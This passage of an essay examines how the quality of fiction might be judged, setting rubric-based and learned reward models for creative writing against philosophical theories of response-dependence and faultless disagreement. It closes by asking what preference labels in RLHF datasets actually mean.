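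They then had language models write 18 responses to each prompt, in styles ranging from a casual Reddit post to polished literary prose, and mixed them with human responses. The full model's top-ranked response was at about the 70th percentile when ranked by the criteria. The top-ranked response by the criteria was only at about the 60th percentile in the full model's ranking, where a random choice would average the 50th. For a prompt about a necromancer, the top-ranked response by the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, with perfect scores for escalation and payoff and zero for voice. The full model's top-ranked response was a narrator's quiet account with no dialogue. Each of these responses placed about tenth out of 22 in the other ranking.

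Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. They argue that selection loses more unstated preference as it gives more weight to stated criteria, and that the reverse doesn't hold. But nobody read the generated stories and said which they preferred, so we know only that the two rankings differ. Some of the asymmetry also follows from the design, because the full model received the criterion scores, while those scores didn't use anything the full model had learned. The researchers also didn't train a generator on either ranking. The fixed-rubric run by Motwani and colleagues is more direct evidence that training can have this effect, because the score rose without a consistent improvement in win rate, though the run covered only one method.

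### How far words can carry a concept

A criterion can also fail because the model applying it interprets it differently than its author did. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied this in a companion paper, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, using two language models. The first labeled texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. The second saw the texts and labels but not the concept, and wrote an instruction to reproduce the labels. The researchers then applied that instruction to new texts and measured how well the labels matched. They repeated this with larger models and improved wording to estimate how well each of about 1,200 concepts could ever be conveyed.

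The concepts fell into three groups. Models can already convey those that depend on a local pattern, such as a surprise ending. Stronger models may be able to convey those that depend on the structure of a whole text, such as whether a story's invented world is coherent. Performance on the third group seemed to level off however large the models became. These concepts, such as "comic voice", mostly involved identity and awareness of social groups. Yet people showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that models handled poorly.

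A phrase can be a usable criterion for one judge and not for another. Two comedy editors may both know what "comic voice" means because they have read the same writers, while a language model using the phrase labels texts inconsistently. The third group warrants some caution because its limits are extrapolations to models far larger than any tested. Success in the game is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the first model had actually labelled the longer jokes as surprising, the second could match the labels perfectly by guessing "longer than average".

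### Training on experts' reasoning

Some researchers have responded by trying to get more out of experts than a list of criteria. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) still uses a rubric, but learns it from experts' margin comments on a text. Each criterion includes the conditions under which it applies, and the method revises the rubric according to how well it predicts the experts' comments. Under a rubric like this, repetition in the passage about the van might be a fault only if it emphasizes details that don't matter later. Such criteria are close to Davies's restricted rules and have the same weakness, because a judge still has to decide which details matter.

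Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, propose replacing the rubric with a model trained on experts' written reasoning. They had first tried a scheme with six main dimensions, each divided into two or three parts, some of which were divided again. It failed because annotators who felt that a paragraph didn't work as a whole couldn't assign the fault to any single item. Zou and Xu blame scoring dimensions separately and adding up the results, because character, plot and tone affect one another.

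In a new method, an interviewer questions an expert about a particular choice in a story until further questions would only produce invented reasons. The result might read, "I first thought she should cry here, but she has hidden her grief from everyone so far, so she should make tea." This puts a judgment into words, but it concerns one story and states no general rule. Sibley thought critics do something similar when they point to *those* pale colours in *that* picture to help someone see its delicacy.

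Zou and Xu trained a small language model on about 100 of these explanations. They tested it on 20 pairs of options for what should happen next in a story, measuring how much more the context raised the probability of the better option than of the worse one. The average difference rose from 14.4 to 23.9, while a similar test on factual questions showed no significant change. The probability of a gain at least this large by chance was 0.041, just under the usual limit of 0.05. But they tested the model at seven stages of training, only two of which gave a probability below 0.05, and chose this result as their main one partly because its probability was the lowest. This selection and the small number of pairs make the evidence weak.

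Zou and Xu also didn't ask anyone to judge stories written by the trained model. They argue that they didn't need to, because a language model uses the same probabilities to assess a text as to write one. This doesn't follow, because a model could learn to give the better of two options more probability than the worse and still give most of its probability to a third continuation that is worse than both. In another test, the trained model gave real published fiction lower probability than the untrained one did. Zou and Xu attribute this to a general narrowing, since the same thing happened with news and popular science, but it doesn't suggest that the model had learned to write better fiction.

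They may also be wrong that rubrics fall short because they ignore how the dimensions interact, since letting the criteria interact didn't help Spangher and colleagues predict upvotes. Experts' reasoning could still teach a model something that rubrics leave out. To test this, a developer could train one copy of a model on a rubric drawn from experts' comments and another on the same experts' reasoning, then have readers compare the two models' stories blind.

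## Quality as a disposition to cause a response

A sugar lump is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Solubility is a disposition, a matter of what the sugar would do under certain conditions. Many philosophers think the quality of a story or a poem is similar. The plain story about the dead father's house could then be good while sitting unread in a drawer, because certain readers would respond to it in a certain way if they read it. Quality would be a fact about the story, as the property account says, but one that depends on readers' minds.

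Philosophers call this view response-dependence. Its general formula is:

x is good if and only if observers O, in conditions C, would respond to x with R.

Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, gives a similar formula for properties such as redness and wrongness, but requires that *any* observer of the right sort would respond that way. This is a demanding standard for stories. If O is the 100 raters who preferred the ornate story by 73 to 27, neither story is better by this standard. A looser version could require only most observers to respond that way, but someone would have to decide how many.

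### The analogy with colour

On the usual account, an apple is red if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. It stays red in the dark, and a colour-blind person who thinks it is brown is mistaken. If beauty works the same way, beauty can depend on feeling and some people can still be wrong about it, which is what Hume wanted.

In *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, the philosopher Alex King tests the analogy by moving from colour to beauty through food. Coffee is bitter if it tastes bitter to people in normal conditions, which exclude having toothpaste on the tongue. A soup is delicious if it gives such people pleasure, and a painting is beautiful if it gives them the appropriate kind of pleasure. We can describe the right conditions for tasting bitterness without praising anyone, but the right conditions for judging whether a soup is delicious or a painting is beautiful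 seem to include discernment and good judgment, which are terms of praise.

King also points out that it would be very surprising if most people with normal eyesight were wrong about which things are red, but much less surprising if most readers were wrong about which poems are good. A critic can also give reasons for admiring a poem, whereas we can only say what causes an apple to look red. Calling a poem good seems to imply that it deserves admiration, but calling an apple red doesn't imply that it deserves to look red.

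The formula works better for people who feel nothing. Mole (2016), in *Real Objective Beauty*, observes that it makes sense to say "This is beautiful, and it fails to move me." Hamlet says something similar when he praises the beauty of mankind and adds that man doesn't delight him. He would be contradicting himself if beauty consisted in the speaker's feelings at that moment. Under the formula, beauty consists in what observers would feel in suitable conditions, so he can be right about beauty while being too miserable to enjoy it.

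### Choosing the observers, conditions and response

In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (2009) proposes that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He then has to ask which conditions are ideal, what valuing is, and who "we" are. Different answers to such questions produce rival theories of quality.

In the audience account, O is the readers a story actually has, C is however they happen to read it, and R is enjoyment. A rater who reads the story on a crowded train therefore counts as much as any other. Replacing actual readers with normal ones, who know the language and aren't exhausted, removes such accidents. But normal readers may still differ widely in experience, since one may have read three novels and another three hundred.

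Monroe Beardsley, who defended unity, complexity and intensity as criteria, relied mostly on C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first considered saying that a work's aesthetic value depends on its capacity to give gratification. But nobody can get more gratification from a work than it has the capacity to give, so that definition would make it impossible to overrate one. He therefore added "when correctly and completely experienced", which allows for a reader who misunderstands a story and enjoys it more than it deserves.

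Alan Goldman takes O to be ideal critics with roughly the qualities Hume listed, but only those who share a given taste. He argues in his chapter of *On Taste* (Aagaard-Mogensen and Forsey, 2019) that people judge wrongly when they violate the standards of their own taste. For example, suppose a lover of plain prose reads the plain story late at night, fails to notice the second mug, and dismisses the story. That reader has made a mistake that a lover of ornament could point out.

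This explains individual errors, but Goldman also uses R to argue that some people have bad taste in general. He says good works engage perception, emotion, imagination and thought together, and keep rewarding people who return to them. Sentimental works appeal only to emotion, didactic ones preach without moving anybody, and derivative ones don't challenge the reader. He adds that taste usually develops in one direction, since few people who love Constable and Turner later prefer Kinkade. But he admits that his own sons prefer rock to classical music after long exposure to both. A reader who only wants to cry over a book hasn't violated any standard of their own, so Goldman needs a further reason why that reader should want the richer experience.

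If R is instead a preference for one work over another, King notes that the formula can explain only "better than", not "good". The Bradley–Terry scores have the same limit. If R is desire, it is unclear what people desire, because they don't want to own everything beautiful, and some works are better for not lasting.

### One poem and three audiences

Matthen's *New Prospects for Aesthetic Hedonism* gives an example of a literary device that works on a particular kind of reader. The narrator of *The Tale of Genji*, Murasaki Shikibu's Japanese court novel, refers to courtiers by their rank or residence, except at the height of the love scenes, when they become "the man" and "the woman". Murasaki's readers would have felt the intimacy, and the brief disappearance of rank, without explanation.

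Suppose a short poem uses the same device. It follows "the Minister of the Left" through a garden at night and ends with the line "The man put out the lamp." Let C be two unhurried readings and R be feeling moved by the last line, and count the poem as good for a group if more than half its members would respond with R under C. Perhaps 80 of 100 readers at Murasaki's court would, but only 15 of 100 commuters today, most of whom would take the line to mean only that someone had gone to bed. Among 100 students who have spent a year reading that court's literature, perhaps 55 would. The same poem is therefore good for the courtiers and the students but not for the commuters.

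The three results don't contradict one another, just as a coat can fit one person and not another. Giving the commuters an explanatory footnote might not remove the difference. Matthen doubts that readers who understand and even admire Murasaki's device can be moved by it as directly as her original readers were.

Matthen would choose the courtiers. He takes O to be people who share the cultural background of the artist's intended audience and have learned how best to enjoy works made for it. His R is a pleasure that keeps people reading and makes the reading easier, as the pleasure of cool water helps a thirsty person drink.

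### If everyone came to love clichés

Suppose that in fifty years nearly everybody loves stories with phrases like "silence pooled like honey". Whether such phrases would then be good depends partly on what R is. Goldman could say that a quick thrill isn't the right response, and that derivative phrases still wouldn't reward anyone for long. This answer deals with ordinary changes of fashion, but people might change more deeply, so that the hundredth such phrase absorbed them as fully as George Eliot's *Middlemarch* absorbs some readers now.

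One way to handle this case is to let O always mean the readers alive at the time. The clichés would then become good. Matthen seems to reason this way about *The Merchant of Venice*, which he thinks has lost some of its aesthetic value for most of us because we can't enjoy the cruelty to Shylock as Shakespeare's audience did. But then nobody could say that readers' taste as a whole had declined, because the standard of quality would have changed with it. Someone could also improve any book without editing it, just by changing readers' tastes.

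The alternative is to fix the standard to present observers, which philosophers call rigidifying it. "Good" then means whatever would produce R in readers as they are now, even when we talk about the future, much as economists state future prices in today's dollars. The clichés would stay bad even though readers had changed. A similar move is available in ethics. Thompson (2020), in *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation*, writes that slavery would remain immoral even if everyone came to accept it. Someone who thinks wrongness depends on human responses could keep this result by fixing wrongness to the responses people have now.

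But it is hard to justify giving present readers this privilege. Hume's contemporaries could have fixed the standard to their own responses, and Bunyan would have ranked below Addison forever. Readers fifty years from now could do the same. If they called honeyed silence good and we called it bad, each group would be describing its own responses, so we wouldn't be disagreeing. Fixing the standard to present readers also means they can't be wrong as a group. We could avoid this by fixing it to how they *would* respond after more practice, but then we would be relying on the ideal critics again.

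Matthen's own definition judges the play by its value for the audience Shakespeare wrote for. By that definition, the play is as good as it was in the 1590s, so the value it has lost must be its value for a different audience.

Most people would probably think that readers who came to love clichés had become worse readers, and that those who stopped enjoying the mockery of Shylock had become better ones. Counting responses can't explain this difference, whether the standard is moving or fixed. The natural explanation is that neither the clichés nor the mockery deserves to be enjoyed.

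### Responses that a work deserves

Some philosophers therefore change the formula so that a work is good if R is a fitting, or merited, response to it. King's example of a work that flatters its audience shows why this helps. Readers might appreciate a poem more because it praises their rare intelligence. If quality consisted in causing appreciation, the flattery would make the poem better. On the revised formula it doesn't, because the flattery increases readers' appreciation without making it more merited.

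The revision loses much of what made response-dependence attractive. The original formula was meant to explain quality using only ordinary facts about works and minds. As King acknowledges, "merited" needs explaining as much as "good" did. If we explain merit by what people would in fact appreciate under certain conditions, we return to the original formula. Otherwise, votes can at most be evidence of merit.

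If R is the judgment that the work is good, the definition leads to a regress. "This story is good" would mean that observers would judge it good, which would mean that they would judge that observers would judge it good, and so on, without any of them ever having to respond to the story. A defender can avoid the regress by choosing a response that doesn't require the idea of goodness, such as pleasure or wanting to read the story again.

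Michael Watkins and James Shelley object to making value consist in responses even then. The debate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is over whether a work's value comes from the pleasure it gives or explains that pleasure. Susan Wolf's example is that *Middlemarch* is a better novel than *The Da Vinci Code*, though most people apparently like the second more. A believer in response-dependence can answer that fully informed readers would take more pleasure in *Middlemarch*. But their pleasure would come from noticing its better structure and prose and its deeper characters, and noticing those things looks very much like noticing that it is the better novel, in which case its value would explain their pleasure.

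One reply is that the features explain both. Readers find the plain story's ending moving because the two mugs prepare for it, so we don't need to add the story's goodness as a further cause. This reply shows that we can explain pleasure without mentioning value, but not that value consists in the pleasure.

Watkins and Shelley say instead that a thing has aesthetic value if it merits being experienced as meriting that very experience. The formula is deliberately circular because it is meant to identify a basic kind of value, not to break it into parts. It fits how admiration feels, since a reader who admires the plain story also feels that it deserves admiration. But an admirer of the ornate story may feel the same way about that one, and the formula gives no way to decide which of them is right.

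### Insight and changes of perspective

King raises a problem for both the causal and the merited versions. Fear is about the fearful thing and amusement is about the joke, but an insight may be about something other than the work that produced it. Someone who finishes the plain story may suddenly understand their own father, for example. Films can also change how people see everything else for a while. After Jean-Luc Godard's *Breathless*, one viewer may find the world weightier and another sillier.

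The causal version could still count these as responses, but then it needs another way to separate responses from side effects. A pill isn't red because swallowing it makes people see red. A visitor to *Sleep No More*, a version of *Macbeth* that the audience walks through, may feel excited by the piece and also cold, but the cold isn't a response of the relevant kind. The obvious test, whether the state is directed at the work, would also exclude insight.

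The merited version runs into the problem of wrong reasons. If a tyrant will hurt anyone who doesn't admire him, people have a reason to admire him, but that reason doesn't make him admirable. King argues that appreciating a novel for the insight it gives us looks similar, since the reason is what we get out of it. Yet insight surely does make novels better.

King considers three replies. A defender could say that insight is only a useful effect of a work, or that it adds to artistic but not aesthetic value. Both exclude something most people consider central to art. King prefers the third, which accepts response-dependence for some properties, such as being funny or sublime, and explains others differently.

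The problem may be smaller than King thinks. A widow who already knows everything the plain story could teach her about grief can still admire it for being insightful. Since she learns nothing from it, she must be admiring something about the story itself. King replies to a similar suggestion by saying that our own gain is also part of why we rightly appreciate such works, but the widow's case suggests that it needn't be.

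### Powers of the object

In *Aesthetic Properties as Powers*, Simoniti (2017) argues that an aesthetic property is an object's power to cause a certain experience in certain observers. Lead is poisonous because of what it does to people, but the poisonousness is a property of the lead. Similarly, a polar bear cub has the power to make people feel sympathy, and its cuteness explains their reaction rather than consisting in it.

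Simoniti's main evidence is another difference from colour. A red room normally keeps looking red, while aesthetic feelings come and go. He imagines the painter Robert Delaunay thrilled by the playful light in the Paris church of Saint-Séverin. The thrill fades as Delaunay concentrates on painting the light over several days, but he still sees its playfulness, perhaps better than before. A jaded Leonardo scholar may likewise see more in the *Mona Lisa* than an excited tourist does. Simoniti concludes that Delaunay and the scholar perceive the power without having the experience. Kant would have denied that they were making judgments of taste.

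Defenders of the usual formula can reply that experts *infer* what others would feel. Simoniti thinks this is backwards, because it makes the expert's response to the painting less direct than the tourist's. But that objection doesn't show that the power is anything more than the painting's visible features and their effects on people. Molière mocked doctors for explaining that opium causes sleep by its power to cause sleep, and explaining sympathy for the cub by its power to cause sympathy is open to the same criticism.

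The more useful part of the theory explains how to test critics' claims. A critic who calls a mountain range beautiful may mean that it can move almost anyone, while a critic who praises a modernist painting may mean only that it can move people familiar with such painting. Once the critic specifies the audience and the strength of the object's power to move them, we can test the claim as we would test whether something is poisonous. We don't first have to establish that the critic is qualified, so the theory avoids the circularity in Hume's account.

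But this makes it easier to be right about a work's powers than about its quality. The ornate story may have the power both to delight hurried raters and to bore experienced ones. Simoniti lets the critic choose the audience but doesn't say which audience's response makes a story good.

A developer who trains a reward model also chooses O, C and R, even if they never say so and think they are only measuring which stories are good. In the example of the two stories, O is the raters who took the job, C includes the time and pay they were given, and R is picking one story over the other. The model's score for a story nobody has read estimates how such people would respond to it in those conditions. The standard stays fixed to those raters unless the developer retrains the model, for example on new votes collected each year.

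## Disagreement in which nobody is wrong

If a courtier calls the poem about the lamp good and a commuter calls it bad, many people would say that the two disagree and that neither has made a mistake. Philosophers call this faultless disagreement, and it is hard to show that it is possible. The two readers can both be right if each is describing how readers of their own kind respond, but then they aren't disagreeing, any more than two people are when one says "I'm cold" and the other says "I'm not cold".

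Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2003) defines a faultless disagreement as a situation in which one thinker believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity believes that Picasso is better. Both know the two artists' work well and have thought about it carefully. Kölbel thinks each may have exactly the opinion she ought to have, in which case changing her mind would be a mistake.

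He doesn't think every dispute about taste is like this. Bob might think Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. A photograph could show him his error.

### A proof that somebody must be wrong

Kölbel also gives a short proof that faultless disagreement is impossible. One premise is the equivalence schema, which states that it is true that p if and only if p. For example, it is true that snow is white if and only if snow is white. The other premise is that it is a mistake to believe something that isn't true. The proof then runs:

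1. Olivia believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity believes that he isn't.
2. Suppose that Matisse is better. By the equivalence schema, Felicity's belief isn't true, so she has made a mistake.
3. Suppose that Matisse isn't better. Then Olivia's belief isn't true, so she has made a mistake.
4. Either way, one of them has made a mistake.

The proof applies equally to disputes about painting and disputes about whether sardines taste good. In surveys, few people say that one side in a dispute about beauty must be wrong. If the majority is right, the proof must contain an error, and theories of taste differ on where it is.

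| Theory | Response to the proof | Olivia and Felicity |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Accepts it | One of them is wrong |
| Contextualism | Rejects step 1, because the two beliefs don't contradict each other | Both are right, about different things |
| Relativism | Changes the second premise, so that a belief is a mistake only if it is untrue from the believer's own perspective | They contradict each other, but neither is mistaken |
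| Expressivism | Denies that the equivalence schema applies to judgments of taste | Neither judgment is true or false |

### Realism

Plain realists say that either Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even if nobody could ever find out which. Kölbel complains that this ignores a difference in how we treat disputes. Two people who disagree about the number of chairs in a room will count again, because at least one of them has made an error. If they disagree about whether sardines are tasty, they usually don't try to settle it. A realist could answer that they don't bother because little depends on sardines. But critics care a great deal about poems, and they don't expect anything like a recount to settle their disputes either.

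Mitigated realists say that Olivia and Felicity may both have used the evidence properly, so neither is to blame, though one of them still has a false belief. Kölbel asks how flawless thinking could produce a false belief if no evidence was missing. If some was missing, he argues, a flawless thinker should have waited before judging. This objection is too quick, because a careful doctor can make a wrong diagnosis after doing every available test. But we know what sort of fact would make the diagnosis wrong, and the realist still has to say what would make Olivia's opinion wrong.

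The philosopher Crispin Wright tried a middle course. When two people disagree, his logic let him accept that "it is not the case that neither is mistaken" without asserting that "one of them is mistaken", because the first statement doesn't imply the second in that logic. Kölbel points out that Wright then has no answer to a plain realist who insists that one of them is mistaken. Wright also can't call them both blameless.

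*Talking with Vultures* (Ferrari and Wright 2017) discusses Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne's example of a talking vulture that declares rotting flesh fabulous. Replying that the vulture is simply wrong would seem chauvinistic. Ferrari and Wright think this is only a symptom of a deeper problem, which is that the realist has to explain what fact the vulture has missed and why people are better than vultures at detecting it. Someone who holds the property account can say more about stories than about carrion, and can point to the two mugs in the plain story. But the vulture could notice the mugs too and still ask why unity should make a story better.

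### Contextualism

Contextualists compare "Matisse is better" to "I have a headache", a sentence each speaker uses to make a different claim. Olivia might mean that she prefers Matisse, or that he is better by her own standard of taste, her group's standard, or the standard of her society's recognized experts. If Felicity is talking about a different standard, the two beliefs are compatible and the proof fails at step 1.

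The usual objection to contextualism is that it removes the fault only by removing the disagreement. If John says "I'm a doctor", it would be odd for Mary to reply, "No, I'm not a doctor." But if John says that the chili is tasty, Mary can sensibly reply, "No, it isn't." In *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, Lasersohn (2005) argues that contextualism treats the two replies alike, so it can't explain why only the first is odd.

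Lasersohn imagines John and Mary on a roller coaster, where Mary says the ride isn't fun and John says it is. A contextualist could say that both mean fun for most people in a group they belong to. But then John could prove his point with a survey, and surely the results wouldn't convince Mary. Similarly, a rater who prefers the plain story can accept that 73 of 100 raters chose the ornate one and still think it is worse.

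Kölbel also objects that believing Matisse is better is not the same as believing that one prefers Matisse. Suppose someone holds both beliefs on Monday, looks at more paintings on Tuesday, and by Wednesday no longer thinks that Matisse is better. They would now say that the first belief was false and the second true, which would be impossible if the two beliefs had the same content.

In *Disagreement about Taste*, Marques and García-Carpintero (2014) defend a version of contextualism that avoids this problem. On their view, "tasty" describes how a food affects people of a certain kind in suitable conditions, much like the formula for response-dependence, rather than how it tastes to the speaker now. A speaker can therefore be wrong about what is tasty. Similarly, someone who changes their mind about Matisse may have discovered that their earlier judgement was wrong by their own standard.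 The view still leaves open the case in which two people have different standards and each applies their own correctly.

### Two trained diners

Marques and García-Carpintero give an example in which two diners disagree about which restaurant is better, Noma or Mugaritz. Both diners have trained their palates as far as anyone could expect, have thought about the question in the best conditions, and are judging only the food.

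These diners are about as close to ideal critics as real people get, so they raise a problem for the ideal-judge account. Suppose that one restaurant is better than another only if ideal critics agree in preferring it. These diners don't agree, so neither restaurant is better. But each diner says that one of them is, so both diners are wrong. Hume could call their preferences blameless, as he does when one reader loves Ovid and another Horace, but he couldn't call both opinions correct. So on this account, ideal critics can differ without fault only if they don't claim that their favourites are better. Both opinions could be correct only if their truth depended on the kind of critic, as contextualists and relativists say.

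If contextualists are right, the diners aren't contradicting each other, and it is puzzling that they seem to disagree. The philosopher Dan López de Sa suggests that people who call something tasty normally presuppose that their listeners share their standard. If both diners assume this, each will think the other must be wrong.

But the diners would probably still feel that they disagreed about the restaurants even after learning that their standards differ. Marques and García-Carpintero contrast this with a dispute about height. One speaker says that Yasser, who is 1.96 metres tall, is short for a basketball player. Another, who draws the line at 1.956 metres, says he isn't. Once they find out where each draws the line, they can only disagree about where to draw it.

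Marques and García-Carpintero explain disagreement in which nobody is wrong as a conflict between desires, meaning that the desires can't all be satisfied. Two people who both want the last piece of cake are in conflict even though they want similar things, while someone who wants the cake has no conflict with someone who is full. If one diner merely wants to eat at Noma and the other at Mugaritz, both can have what they want. But if one wants them both to prefer Noma and the other wants them both to prefer Mugaritz, at least one will be disappointed. People might have such desires because shared preferences help groups coordinate, for example when critics have to agree on a list of the world's 50 best restaurants.

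This explains why critics on a panel keep arguing, but it doesn't cover every disagreement. A diner who loves Noma might want everyone else to prefer Mugaritz, to make it easier to get a table at Noma. This diner would still disagree with Mugaritz's admirers, even though both sides want the admirers to keep preferring Mugaritz.

### Relativism

Ferrari and Wright list three attractive assumptions about taste: that judgments of taste can be true or false, that people who seem to disagree about them really do disagree, and that the world doesn't settle who is right. Expressivists reject the first, contextualists the second and realists the third. Relativism is appealing because it keeps all three.

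Relativists say that one of them, Olivia or Felicity, accepts the same claim that the other rejects, but that its truth varies with perspective, just as the claim that it is raining can be true at noon and false at one o'clock. Kölbel therefore changes the second premise of his proof to say that it is a mistake to believe what isn't true *from one's own perspective*. Each woman's belief is true from her own perspective, so neither has made a mistake.

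Lasersohn makes this more precise by adding a judge, the person whose taste counts, to the things on which truth depends. A contextualist would analyse John's and Mary's remarks about the chili as two compatible claims:

tasty(chili, John) and not-tasty(chili, Mary)

On Lasersohn's account, John and Mary contradict each other when John asserts tasty(chili) and Mary asserts its negation. The content they disagree about doesn't include a judge, but its truth depends on one. At the same world and time, tasty(chili) can therefore be true relative to John and false relative to Mary.

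MacFarlane (2012) writes, in a draft of his book on relative truth, that adding a judge isn't enough to make a view relativist in the way that matters. If the judge were always the speaker, Olivia's taste would make her claim true no matter who assessed it, and Felicity would be wrong to call it false. On MacFarlane's view, the taste that counts is the assessor's, so Olivia can correctly call the claim true and Felicity can correctly call it false.

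Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, asks what in people's use of language would show that a claim's truth depends on the taste of the person assessing it. MacFarlane answers that people have to take back claims when their tastes change. Ten-year-old Joey loves fish sticks and says they are tasty. If he dislikes them at twenty, he assesses the old claim by his adult taste and should retract it. If its truth depended instead on his taste when he made it, he could let it stand.

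Marques and García-Carpintero reply that a sincere and reasonable adult has no such obligation. This seems right about fish sticks. People do take back opinions of books, but often because they think their judgment has improved, not merely changed. Suppose a reader spends ten years on ornate stories and loses patience with plain ones. MacFarlane's theory would require this reader to retract earlier praise of a plain story, even if the earlier judgment was more perceptive.

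Paul Boghossian doubts that anyone in a dispute could regard it as faultless. If Olivia believes Matisse is better and Felicity disagrees, Olivia has to think Felicity's belief is false, and so that Felicity has made a mistake. Dugas (2018), in *Relativism, Faultlessness, and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, answers that Felicity's belief is false only by Olivia's standard, whereas relativism requires Felicity to follow her own. But Olivia must then say, "Felicity's belief is false, but she hasn't made a mistake," which sounds odd. Palmira, in *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, objects that people have the impression that neither party is at fault *at all*. If being at fault means believing something false, the relativist can say only that each is free of fault by her own standard.

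Dugas has a different objection, that relativism, like contextualism, cannot account for disagreement. Two people might live in different possible worlds, one in which Donald Trump won the 2016 presidential election and one in which he lost. The first rightly believes that he won, and the second rightly believes that he lost. They don't disagree, because each belief is true in the world that matters for it. Olivia's and Felicity's beliefs are likewise each true by the standard that matters for it, so it is unclear why the two women should count as disagreeing.

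On this view, arguing also seems to lose its point once each person has applied their own standard correctly. If liquorice is tasty by my standard, that gives you no reason to change your mind. Dugas quotes MacFarlane's admission that such a dispute may go on "until the game gets boring". But few readers can be sure that they have applied their own standard correctly. A reader who points out the mugs may be showing another reader something that also counts as good by the other's standard, so they often have plenty to argue about before they reach that point.

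### Expressivism and a hybrid

According to expressivists, "Matisse is better" expresses an attitude, as applause does, and so is neither true nor false. Kölbel replies with a dilemma. On A. J. Ayer's simple version of expressivism, judgments of taste have no logical relations to one another, so Olivia and Felicity aren't disagreeing. Later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn say that such judgments can be inconsistent. But then Kölbel can restate his proof without the word "true", using the premise that it is a mistake to judge that p if not-p. He again concludes that either Olivia or Felicity has made a mistake.

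An expressivist could reject this premise too and say that attitudes can clash without either being a mistake. MacFarlane accepts that there are many kinds of disagreement, not all of them best understood as being about whether a claim is true. But the expressivist then has to say which differences in attitude count as disagreements, as the example of the cake shows.

A hybrid theory from 2022 combines expressivism with relativism. It responds to Gottlob Frege's objection that opinions couldn't contradict one another if each were true only for the person who held it. The theory accepts that Olivia and Felicity aren't contradicting each other. According to its relativist part, neither is wrong because each judgment is true relative to the person who makes it. They still disagree, according to its expressivist part, because Olivia's praise of Matisse also expresses an attitude. That attitude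 commits her to judging the matter only from perspectives on which he is better, and Felicity refuses to share those perspectives.

This plausibly describes many arguments about art, but it gives up relativism's supposed main advantage over contextualism, the claim that Olivia and Felicity contradict each other. A contextualist could add the same clash of attitudes, and Marques and García-Carpintero's conflict of desires is already close to it. The hybrid's defenders also argue against contextualism that someone who says "Roller coasters are fun" and then "Well, they're fun for me" seems to be adding something, which would be strange if the first sentence already meant the second. A contextualist can reply that the speaker is clarifying whose standard they meant. The two theories therefore differ less than their names suggest.

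### Relative truth and equal taste

Relativism about what "better" means differs from the claim that all tastes are equally good. A relativist says that the truth of "the ornate story is better" depends on a standard, but people can still misapply their own standards. A relativist can therefore call a lover of plain prose careless for overlooking the second mug, and call Bob uninformed until he has seen the photograph.

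Criticizing a standard itself is harder for a relativist. According to Dugas, Kölbel refuses to rank standards because he thinks that privileging some would go against relativism's basic commitments. But relativism as a theory of meaning doesn't seem to require this refusal. A relativist could believe and defend the claim that experienced readers have better taste, while holding that its truth also depends on a perspective. Contextualism doesn't imply that all standards are equal either. If "better" means better by the standard of society's recognized experts, a reader who disagrees with those experts is wrong.

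### What a preference label means

Suppose 73 raters choose an ornate story, A, over a plain one, B, while 27 choose B, and the dataset contains the label "A is better than B". If realists are right and one story really is better, one of the two groups has made an error. A developer who treats the 27 choices for B as errors also assumes that the majority is right, which realism alone doesn't justify.

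For a contextualist, a rater who chooses B is saying that B is better by their own standard, which can be true however many others choose A. Deleting the 27 minority labels as errors would therefore remove true statements from the dataset. The most common label would describe only the standard of the largest group.

For a relativist, all 100 raters answered the same question, but we can't tell whether an answer is true without knowing the judge. The dataset therefore has to record who gave each label. Some researchers already do this and call it perspectivism. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes a weak version, which acknowledges that raters differ but still produces one label for each item, and a strong version, which keeps the whole distribution of labels. The paper also criticizes existing work for mostly reducing disagreement to a single demographic or social dimension.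 This would worry a relativist, since two commuters of the same age can have different tastes in prose.

If MacFarlane is right, knowing who the rater was still doesn't settle whether the label is true, because anyone who assesses the label judges it by their own taste. A developer who prefers the plain story could correctly call all 73 majority labels false. Some developers do use their own preferences as the standard, though probably not for this reason. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researchers who trained InstructGPT as saying they were aligning it to "our preferences". The researchers also used 75% agreement with their own labels as a rough cutoff when choosing raters. Coyne calls this the extension model, because raters extend the designers' judgments to new cases.

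Coyne distinguishes between treating labels as evidence of a fact, as evidence of what a community prefers, and as decisions by people with authority. Agreement among raters is a sensible check if they are all trying to detect one fact, but a poor one if the aim is to find out what different people like. On the third model, raters have authority as representatives of the public, and their vote can settle what a system should do without any claim that the answer is correct.

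An expressivist would treat the labels as expressions of approval, like applause, which could be insincere or hasty but not false. A reward model trained on such labels would predict how people will react, and on this view there is no further fact about which story is better that the model could get wrong.

The word "disagreement" can favour one of these theories. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) notes that the researcher Barbara Plank prefers "human label variation" when several views are plausible, because "disagreement" could imply that at least one judgment is incorrect. Kölbel's proof is meant to show that every disagreement involves at least one incorrect judgment.

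Even a contextualist can't assume that every label is a true report of a preference, because the rater may not have one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without having an opinion, or construct a preference on the spot. In data on whether model outputs were harmful, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The figure for stories may differ.

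A developer therefore needs a way to tell a careless rater from one with unusual taste. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) separates a rater's reliability, meaning consistency, from the position they take. The developer could show each rater the same two stories again a week later, with their places on the screen swapped. Someone who picks the plain story both times probably does prefer it, even if nearly everyone else disagrees. The developer learns nothing about either story from a rater who picks whichever one is on the left. A rater who switches for any other reason is harder to classify, because a second reading may have changed their mind.

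## How far competent judges agree

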